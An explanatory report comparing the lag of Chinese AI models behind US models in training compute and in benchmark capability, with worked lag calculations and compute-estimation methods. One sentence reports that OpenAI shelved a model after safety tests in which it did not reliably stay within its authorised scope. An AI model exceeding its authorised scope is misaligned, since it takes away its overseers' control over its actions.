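# How far Chinese AI models trail US models in training compute and in capability

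## The two lags and why they differ

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As of September 2025, over half of the known large-scale models in Epoch AI's public database, *Data on AI Models*, came from US developers and a quarter from Chinese ones. The best US models have been stronger than the best Chinese ones since at least 2023, and analysts usually state the gap in months. The compute lag is how many months Chinese models trail US models in training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. The capability lag is how many months they trail in performance, which in practice is measured by test scores.

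Chinese models' estimated lag in training compute is about three times as long as their lag in capability. In January 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese language models would need about two years to reach the training compute that the trend for models from the rest of the world had already reached. On 2 January 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series that, by its calculation, Chinese models had trailed the US frontier (the best US model at each date) by an average of seven months since 2023.

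The difference between these numbers is surprising because adding compute has been the most dependable way to improve a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, starts from that premise and puts the compute shortfall of many Chinese companies at about tenfold. If performance depended only on compute, a two-year lag in compute should produce a lag of roughly two years in performance.

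### Training runs and FLOP

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the process that sets those numbers. The developer feeds text through the model, which predicts each next word or fragment of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months, over trillions of words.

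The final training run produces the released model, but the experiments and failed attempts before it can cost far more. Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each addition or multiplication of two numbers counts as one operation. (FLOPS, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over 30 models of roughly GPT-4's scale. When a developer does not publish the total, Epoch estimates it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and the length of the run. It rates an estimate "confident" if it should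 be right within a factor of three in either direction, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30.

Pre-training is the initial pass over large text collections. Post-training is all the training that follows, on worked examples, on people's ratings of the model's answers, and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67 per cent to 7. If that is even roughly right, a FLOP count that covers only pre-training misses far more of the work now than it did two years ago. Training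 also competes for chips with inference, the running of finished models for users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pre-training runs to this trade-off.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH of competition mathematics problems. Other benchmarks test whether a model can repair software or break into a simulated computer network. Each covers a narrow range of abilities, so Epoch AI combines many into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, eight ECI points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

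Epoch's own table of models puts the puzzle in concrete form. These are seven of its entries, with the developers' countries added:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grade of estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 138.7 |
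| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.1 |

All three Chinese models scored well above GPT-4 with roughly a fifth of its training compute. Grok 3 used nearly ninety times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same, but this is an extreme case, since Epoch AI considers Grok 3 probably inefficient for its size. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It used about 14 times the compute of the Qwen3 model from the month before and led it by less than five points, though the GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative and the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Epoch AI lists the training compute of several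 later US models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as unknown.

A gap in benchmark scores also can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea reported in October 2026 that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The same ranking had only three Chinese models in its top 15.

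### The developers, and what open weights are

Four US companies account for most of the frontier. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. Its GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score in September 2026, at 166 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was second with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

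DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad. Its R1 model unsettled stock markets in January 2025, and at the end of that year it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, by Qian's count. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. Even so, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of the Qwen team, has said US laboratories have ten to a hundred times the compute of their Chinese counterparts. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes the GLM series, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. MiniMax is a smaller start-up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together.

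Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. Most of the leading US models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's service. But OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba offers its large Qwen3-Max only as a service. A study that compares open with closed models therefore gives only a rough estimate of the gap between China and the United States.

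### Why the number of months matters

Export policy is the oldest reason. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Epoch AI names two related bottlenecks. The equipment controls make it more expensive for China to produce enough chips, and the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, so Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them. Whether the controls work depends partly on which lag one looks at. Lea takes the narrowing gap on LiveBench as a reason to doubt their usefulness. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, granted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had in some respects come close to US models at lower cost, but concluded that the controls mattered more than before. Anthropic has since made a similar case in a policy paper,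 which credits the controls with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, with export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on training from US models' outputs all hindering Chinese developers.

The size of the lead also matters in arguments for slowing AI development. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Someone using Epoch's compute trend to measure the lead might allow a slowdown of two years, while someone using the capability index might allow about seven months. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear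 answer. Qian suspects that no measurement would settle the matter, because talk of China catching up continued over the past year even though Chinese models kept trailing in evaluations.

The lag also affects how soon dangerous capabilities spread. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, block some requests and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and users can remove any remaining safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated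 six to seven months on its cyber index in October. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones and cover only cyber skills, though the top open model in each case came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Candidate explanations

Chinese models trail US models by two years in training compute but only about seven months in performance. The proposed explanations for this difference could all be true.

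- Training methods improve every year, so a Chinese developer can match an older US model with much less compute than the US developer needed.
- Chinese developers may copy methods that US companies found through expensive experiments, and so avoid much of the cost of research.
- Scarce chips may push Chinese researchers to invent more efficient methods of their own.
- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger, model, may pass on abilities that would otherwise take far more compute; US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on US models, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.
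- The benchmarks in common use may favour the skills at which Chinese models do best.
- Scores may overstate ability, either because test questions leaked into the training data (contamination) or because developers tuned their models to well-known tests.
- The compute estimates may compare the wrong quantities, since they describe single training runs and leave out most of what a developer spends on research.
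- Capability may follow compute with a delay, in which case a compute gap that has widened recently would not yet show up in full.
- The two lags may be different kinds of interval: Epoch's two years is the time Chinese developers would need to reach a level of compute that others had already reached, its seven months is the time since US models stood where Chinese models stand, and even on a single index, as scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out, the answer depends on which US model one picks for the comparison.

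## How a gap between models is converted into months

A gap between two models is measured as a ratio or a difference, such as one developer using ten times as much compute or one model scoring six points higher on an index. To express the gap in months, an analyst divides it by a rate of progress. The result depends on whose rate of progress the analyst uses, which earlier model they count as a match, and what date they assign to that model.

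### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Only the second involves a forecast. scaling01 notes that people usually mean the backward-looking lag when they talk about "the gap".

Training compute grows by multiplication, so the conversion uses logarithms. Let R be the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and let g be the factor by which compute grows in a year. After t years, compute has grown by a factor of g multiplied by itself t times. The lag is the t at which that growth equals R:

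lag in years = ln R / ln g

The backward-looking lag is the time the leader took to cover the gap, so g is the leader's growth factor. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to cover it, so g is the follower's growth factor instead.

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the leader's compute grows 4.8-fold a year while the follower's grows 2.9-fold. The backward-looking lag is ln 10 / ln 4.8 = 1.47 years, or about 17.6 months. The forward-looking lag is ln 10 / ln 2.9 = 2.16 years, or about 26 months. Both lags describe the same gap, and they would be equal only if both sides' compute grew at the same rate.

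| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Backward-looking lag (leader grows 4.8x a year) | Forward-looking lag (follower grows 2.9x a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 3 | 8.4 months | 12.4 months |
| 10 | 17.6 months | 26.0 months |
| 30 | 26.0 months | 38.3 months |

A forward-looking lag of 26 months means that the follower would take 26 months to reach the leader's current compute. The leader would by then have about 30 times that amount, so the follower would still be behind. At these growth rates, both lags also lengthen. After one year, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's would rise from 10 to about 16.6, the backward-looking lag to 21.5 months, and the forward-looking lag to 31.6 months.

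The table also indicates how much an error in a compute estimate matters. At 4.8x a year, the margin that Epoch AI allows for a "confident" estimate equals more than eight months. The margin for a "likely" estimate equals the whole 17.6 months in the example, so there would be no lag if the follower's estimate were ten times too low.

R and g must also describe the same quantity. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) cites a conversion by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The institute estimates that the top US laboratories have roughly 16 times the AI compute of the Chinese ones, and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relation between compute and capability. With g at 4.8x a year, the formula converts a 16-fold gap into 21 months. A result of 13 months would require a g of about 13. Compute alone has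 not grown that fast in the example above, so the institute's conversion probably includes other sources of progress, such as better training methods.

Epoch AI designed the ECI's scale to be linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at any level. Converting a gap on an index like this therefore needs no logarithms, and the lag in years is the gap in points divided by the points gained per year. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. A six-point gap is therefore a lag of one year at the older rate and about five months at the newer one.

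### Finding the match for Kimi K3

A backward-looking lag requires a date on which the US frontier was at the Chinese model's level. Usually no such date exists, because developers release models weeks or months apart and two models almost never have identical scores. scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. The first is to use the release date of the next US model above the Chinese one, which makes the lag too short because the US frontier had already passed the Chinese level by then. The second is to use the next US model below, which makes the lag too long because that model came out before the frontier reached the Chinese level. The third is to fit a smooth line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

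scaling01 prefers the lines because they favour neither side and show whether the gap is growing. They also have weaknesses. The result depends on the type of curve, and a line hides any sudden break in the trend.

The worked example in scaling01's essay is Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI had not yet scored K3 on the index, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 (90 per cent interval 153.9 to 158.2) from benchmark results published by Epoch and Moonshot. That put K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The backward-looking lag was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months. K3 scored much closer to the older model, so a straight-line interpolation between the two dates also gave 5.3 months. The trend lines gave 6.1 months.

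Epoch AI has since scored K3 itself. In its data of 1 September 2026 the model stands at 157.3, almost two points above the preliminary figure, with a 90 per cent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Its neighbours are the same two models, now at 156.2 and 158.6. The bracket does not change, but K3 moves to near the middle of it:

| Method | Lag with the July score (155.5) | Lag with Epoch's September score (157.3) |
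|---|---|---|
| Next US model above (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Next US model below (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Interpolation between the two | 5.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Distance between the Chinese and US trend lines | 6.1 months | not calculated |
| K3's own score read off Epoch's frontier line | not calculated | 5.1 months |

The distance between the trend lines is the longest of these lags because it measures the typical Chinese frontier model at that date rather than K3 itself. scaling01 concedes that this method could put K3 at a disadvantage if the model had broken the trend, but doubts that it had. scaling01 sees two changes of trend in the past five years, one of them debatable, and neither had to do with model size, whereas K3's main novelty was its size, a little less than twice that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

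Scores from different editions of the index are not directly comparable. Epoch AI fits its statistical model to all the results together, so new results for one model can slightly shift the scores of others. In the September data, GPT-5.3 Codex scores above scaling01's July figure for K3, so comparing that figure with the September table would place K3 one step lower and give a lag of 5.3 to 7.1 months.

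### How one release can move the lag

Epoch AI's seven-month average, the capability lag that commentators quote most often, comes from a variant of the "next model above" method. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last time the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. That day's lag is the time since then.

With the September scores, this rule gives K3 a lag of 4.4 months on its release day, because GPT-5.4 Pro was 1.2 points better and had come out on 5 March. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as GPT-5.4 Pro's equal. The rule would then have measured the lag from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and given 2.8 months. K3's 90 per cent interval is about five points wide. If the US scores stay fixed, the lower end of that interval gives a lag of 5.3 months and the upper end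 2.8. The scores are therefore far too uncertain to support a single lag stated to one decimal place.

The lag also grows by one day every day between Chinese releases, then drops when a better Chinese model appears. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model in Epoch's table was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6, and its lag by this rule was 7.1 months. K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months overnight. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3, and the lag had grown back to 5.9 months. Epoch's average covers every day of this cycle, while an estimate made on the release day of a strong Chinese model measures the lag at its lowest point. Comparing K3's 4.4 months with the long-run average of seven months therefore exaggerates how much China had caught up.

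### Projecting when China reaches the US level

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 needed a level for Chinese models to reach and chose Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had published only its own version of the capabilities index for this model. scaling01 converted the result to Epoch's scale and got 161, with a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166. The projections extend three trend lines to that score:

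| Trend line | Date it reaches 161 | Lag after 7 April 2026 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| All Chinese frontier models | 7 March 2027 | 11 months | 8.7 to 14.4 |

These intervals are probably too narrow. For the national line, scaling01 says the band holds Mythos Preview's score and release date fixed. If Mythos Preview's true score were at the lower end of its own interval, Moonshot, gaining 13.8 points a year, would match it 2.6 months earlier, and if it were at the upper end, 4.3 months later.

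In the central estimates, the forward-looking lag is almost twice the backward-looking one, but much of the difference comes from when scaling01 starts counting. It counts the forward-looking lag from the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than three months before K3 came out. Counted from K3's release, Moonshot's line reaches 161 after 5.3 months and Z.ai's after 5.5, close to the backward-looking figures. The formula would predict this, since Moonshot's line rises at almost the same rate as the US frontier.

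The right starting point depends on the question. China's delay in gaining an ability after the United States runs from the date the US model appeared. An estimate of how long a US pause could last should start from today, because the months since that date have already passed. Amodei's argument about pacing depends on the second measure.

A backward-looking lag is easily mistaken for a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as US models did six and a half months ago. It then predicts that whatever worries readers about the strongest US models will arrive from China about six months later. That forecast holds only if Chinese models keep improving as fast as US models did over the past half-year. scaling01's projected lags for a Chinese model as strong as Mythos Preview range from nearly nine months to eleven.

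The pace of Chinese progress may also depend on what US companies do. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain from following close behind, partly through distillation, so if US laboratories held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. If so, a US pause would slow Chinese developers too, and a projection from past Chinese growth would put the catch-up date too early.

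The leader can pull far ahead without immediately changing the backward-looking lag. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, five points above Mythos Preview, which added about four months to the time Chinese models would need to catch up at Moonshot's pace. But K3's backward-looking lag at release is unchanged, because Astra did not change the date when US models first passed K3's score.

### Release dates and internal dates

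Every lag so far uses the date on which a model became public or its developer announced it. But a developer has a model before anyone outside does, and the delay can differ between the two countries. Suppose a Chinese model matches an older US one. The lag between the dates on which the developers finished them is:

lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + US delay − Chinese delay

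If US companies hold a finished model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the lag measured from release dates is two months too short. The measured lag is too long if Chinese companies hold their models longer than US companies do.

The measured lag can depend considerably on whether a model is dated from its first publication or its release. Epoch AI's data lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as first published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. The first Chinese model to score above it in the September data was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, which was 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its first publication. The longer lag is fair only if the model OpenAI presented in December was as good as the one it released in April.

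scaling01 met the same difficulty with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's documentation, employees could use it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Starting from that date would add 1.4 months to each projection, so Moonshot's 8.6 months would become about ten. scaling01 still used 7 April, for two reasons: the version that employees had in February may not have been the one Anthropic later described, and nobody outside knows when the other companies' models became available internally. An internal date for one model and public dates for all the rest would bias the comparison in the other direction. General availability came later again. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, came out on 9 June, so the dates for roughly this level of ability span three and a half months.

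Some models never get a public release date. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If that model is stronger than the public frontier, the forward-looking lag is already longer than public scores suggest. The backward-looking lag will be understated later, when a Chinese model reaches the same level and analysts have to match it to the first US model of that strength to be released. In an extreme case, a Chinese model could appear to lead with an ability that OpenAI had had in-house since September 2026.

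ChinaTalk argues that release dates generally understate the US lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their strongest models internally for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Its author adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month gap for this reason, but that figure is a personal estimate. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by US companies could add about one month.

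Both adjustments depend on how long US companies held back the models that Chinese ones are now matching. For K3 these are GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, whose internal dates are unknown. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close to the frontier because US companies were holding back their best models, partly over legal uncertainty about systems with dangerous cyber, chemical or biological abilities. Releasing those models earlier would have made K3 look weaker next to the newest US systems and lengthened its forward-looking lag, but not its backward-looking lag, because all of them were stronger than K3. The long delays of 2026 will distort the backward-looking lag only once Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview.

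## Dating the training-compute lag from databases of AI models

Outsiders with access to a model can benchmark it, but they can't repeat its training run to measure the compute. Most developers of leading models also don't disclose how much compute they used, so any figure for the compute lag rests on estimates. The *Estimation* page of Epoch AI's database documentation describes its two main methods, which are counting the operations in a training run and inferring the total from the chips used.

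### Counting the operations

For a language model, the count is a single multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, they multiply each parameter by an input and add the product to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. Going through the data more than once multiplies the result by the number of passes.

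DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model that DeepSeek turned into R1, is a good test of the formula because DeepSeek published both inputs. It has 671 billion parameters, but its design is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

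6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's database gives a slightly higher figure, 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Later stages of training may explain the difference. After the main run, which took 2,664,000 chip-hours, DeepSeek used another 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. If the number of operations grew in proportion to the chip-hours, these stages would bring the total to 3.4 × 10²⁴.

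The formula is easy to misuse. Putting in all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too much and almost three times the estimate for GPT-4. Papers also differ on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. Epoch AI counts two, so its staff have to double any figure from a paper that counts one. Forgetting to double the figure for a Chinese model would lengthen its backward-looking lag by about five months.

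### Working back from the chips

The alternative is to ask how much arithmetic the chips could have done:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI estimates typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

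DeepSeek published its chip-hours too, so the two methods can be compared on the same model. It used 2.788 million hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, they would have done between 3.0 and 5.0 × 10²⁴. The operation count falls within that range and implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed.

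This agreement depends on the choice of peak speed, though. The H800 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of the work. Using the 8-bit speed and assuming the usual utilisation would give 6 to 10 × 10²⁴ operations, two to three times the count.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has the inputs, because utilisation is usually an assumption. There is little evidence on utilisation. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, an earlier guide to both methods, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30 per cent for large language models but were unsure what rate was best. When Epoch AI later broke down the growth of training compute into its causes, only 22 of the models it studied had utilisation estimates.

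The type of chip can also be a guess. For Chinese developers the guess is usually an Nvidia chip, which is probably right. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) concluded that Chinese companies often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large ones on them. This was their best guess from the skills listed in the postings, and they had no figures for each company's compute.

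For the largest US models, neither method has good inputs. The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP applies the chip method to second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, which is equal to 17 months of growth at 4.8x a year, about as long as the lag these estimates are supposed to measure.

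### Inferring compute from test scores

If a developer has disclosed too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, a technique called imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The estimate is the median over all the benchmarks on which the model has a score. Training methods improve over time, so Epoch AI builds the curves only from models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

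To check the method, they hid the known compute of one model at a time and imputed it. The result was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Four of the tests were:

| Model | Developer's country | Actual compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | China | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | China | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
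| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | US | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The imputed compute was too high for all three Chinese models. Three models are too few to establish a bias, but there is reason to expect one, because the curve gives the compute that a model of ordinary efficiency would have needed to reach the score. It therefore overstates the compute of an unusually efficient model. If DeepSeek had kept the details of V2 secret, an imputed figure would have overstated its compute by the equivalent of 17 months of growth at 2.9x a year.

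Imputing training compute from benchmark scores makes it circular to compare the compute lag with the capability lag. If an analyst imputed every model's compute, the compute gap would be the score gap in different units, and nobody could tell whether Chinese developers get more performance out of each FLOP. Epoch AI warns users to leave imputed values out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores. Most of the imputed values are for closed US models, including Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If those models were more efficient than the ones used to fit the curves, their imputed compute is too high and the estimated compute lag is too long.

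Imputation also became much less useful around the end of 2024. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because part of their score comes from the extra computation they do while answering. Epoch also declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had imputed. Methods had improved in the meantime, so the figure would probably have been too high.

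### The January 2025 comparison

In January 2025, Epoch AI used its database to estimate that Chinese language models were about two years behind in training compute. The researchers compared two trends rather than one Chinese model with one US model, and they prepared the data in five steps.

1. They took a copy of the database as it stood on 7 January 2025, with 2,361 models. Some important models had no compute figure, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they imputed values for 11 of them. Then they dropped every model that still lacked a compute figure or a date, which left 2,233.
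2. They labelled a model Chinese if at least one of the organisations that developed it had its headquarters in China. This gave 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. The second group covers the whole rest of the world, although US companies trained most of its largest models.
3. They removed two outliers, the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They also removed models that someone had adapted from an existing model in separate work, such as Google's medical model Med-PaLM, so as not to count the same training run twice.
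4. Within each group, they kept a model only if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They call this the rolling top ten.
5. From those, they kept the language models and the multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

The order of the last two steps matters because language models before 2020 were much smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds. Taking the top ten of all systems first removes those early language models, which caught up quickly and would otherwise make the trend look steeper than the growth of the frontier.

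The researchers used ten models rather than only the largest because record-breaking runs are too rare for reliable statistics. The trend lines therefore describe a country's leading group of models, and the largest training run at a given time can be well above the line.

Next they fitted a line to each group on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line. They let each line change slope once, and tried every month with at least ten models on each side as the date of the change. The line could also jump up at that date, but not down, because they considered a sudden fall in frontier compute implausible.

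They chose between these versions using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. If two versions scored within two points of each other, they chose the one that better predicted models left out of the fit. If those predictions were about equally good, they chose the simplest version.

Finally, they estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples from the data, with some models appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and repeated the whole fitting procedure on each. They took the range that contained the middle 90 per cent of the results.

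The trend in Chinese training compute changed slope in October 2021 and has risen 2.9x a year since. The trend for the rest of the world rises 4.8x a year, with no change of slope. If both estimates are right, the Chinese trend would need about two years to reach the rest of the world's January 2025 level.

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year after the change of slope, so the restrictions can't have caused it. They may have slowed the growth of Chinese training compute afterwards, but a model with one change of slope can't separate the two effects.

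The two-year figure depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the researchers had taken the versions with the lowest BIC, the Chinese line would have jumped in April 2021 and then risen 3.5x a year, and the other line would have changed slope in December 2019 and then risen 4.3x a year. With Chinese growth at 3.5x, the lag would be about a year and a half. These versions had nearly the same BIC as the ones the researchers chose, so the data support this shorter lag nearly as well as the two-year one.

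The growth rates also changed when the researchers used other settings. Using only the largest model in each group gave 3.1x a year for China and 4.2x elsewhere. Letting a line segment be fitted to as few as five models instead of ten gave 4.4x outside China. Compute grew faster outside China in every pairing they reported, so the finding that the compute gap was widening is more robust than the estimated lag in months.

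### Two years forward, sixteen months back

The two-year lag is the time the Chinese trend, growing at 2.9x a year, would need to reach the January 2025 level of the trend outside China. Two years of growth at that rate is a factor of 2.9 × 2.9 = 8.4, so the trend outside China was at about 8.4 times the Chinese level in January 2025.

At 4.8x a year, the rate outside China, the backward-looking lag is ln 8.4 / ln 4.8 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months. The same calculation for the other version of the fit gives:

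| Version of the fit | Growth in China | Growth elsewhere | Forward-looking lag | Implied ratio | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' choice | 2.9x a year | 4.8x a year | 24 months | 8.4 | 16 months |
| Lowest BIC | 3.5x a year | 4.3x a year | 18 months | 6.5 | 15 months |

The forward-looking lag differs by six months between the two versions, but the backward-looking lag differs by only about one month because it doesn't depend on a forecast of Chinese growth. Rounding changes the backward-looking lag more than the choice of version does. If "about two years" means anything between 21 and 27 months, this lag is between 14 and 18 months.

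A comparison without any imputed values gives a similar ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on its parameters and training data. That is 11 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later. This compares only two models, but both estimates use the same method and rely on the developers' disclosures. The researchers also repeated the January 2025 analysis without the 11 imputed values and found no noticeable change, so circularity is probably not a serious problem for that study.

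The backward-looking compute lag of 16 months, not the two-year figure, is the right one to compare with the seven-month capability lag. By that measure, the compute lag is a little over twice the capability lag instead of more than three times. The change of definition accounts for about eight of the 17 months between the two headline figures, which leaves about nine to explain.

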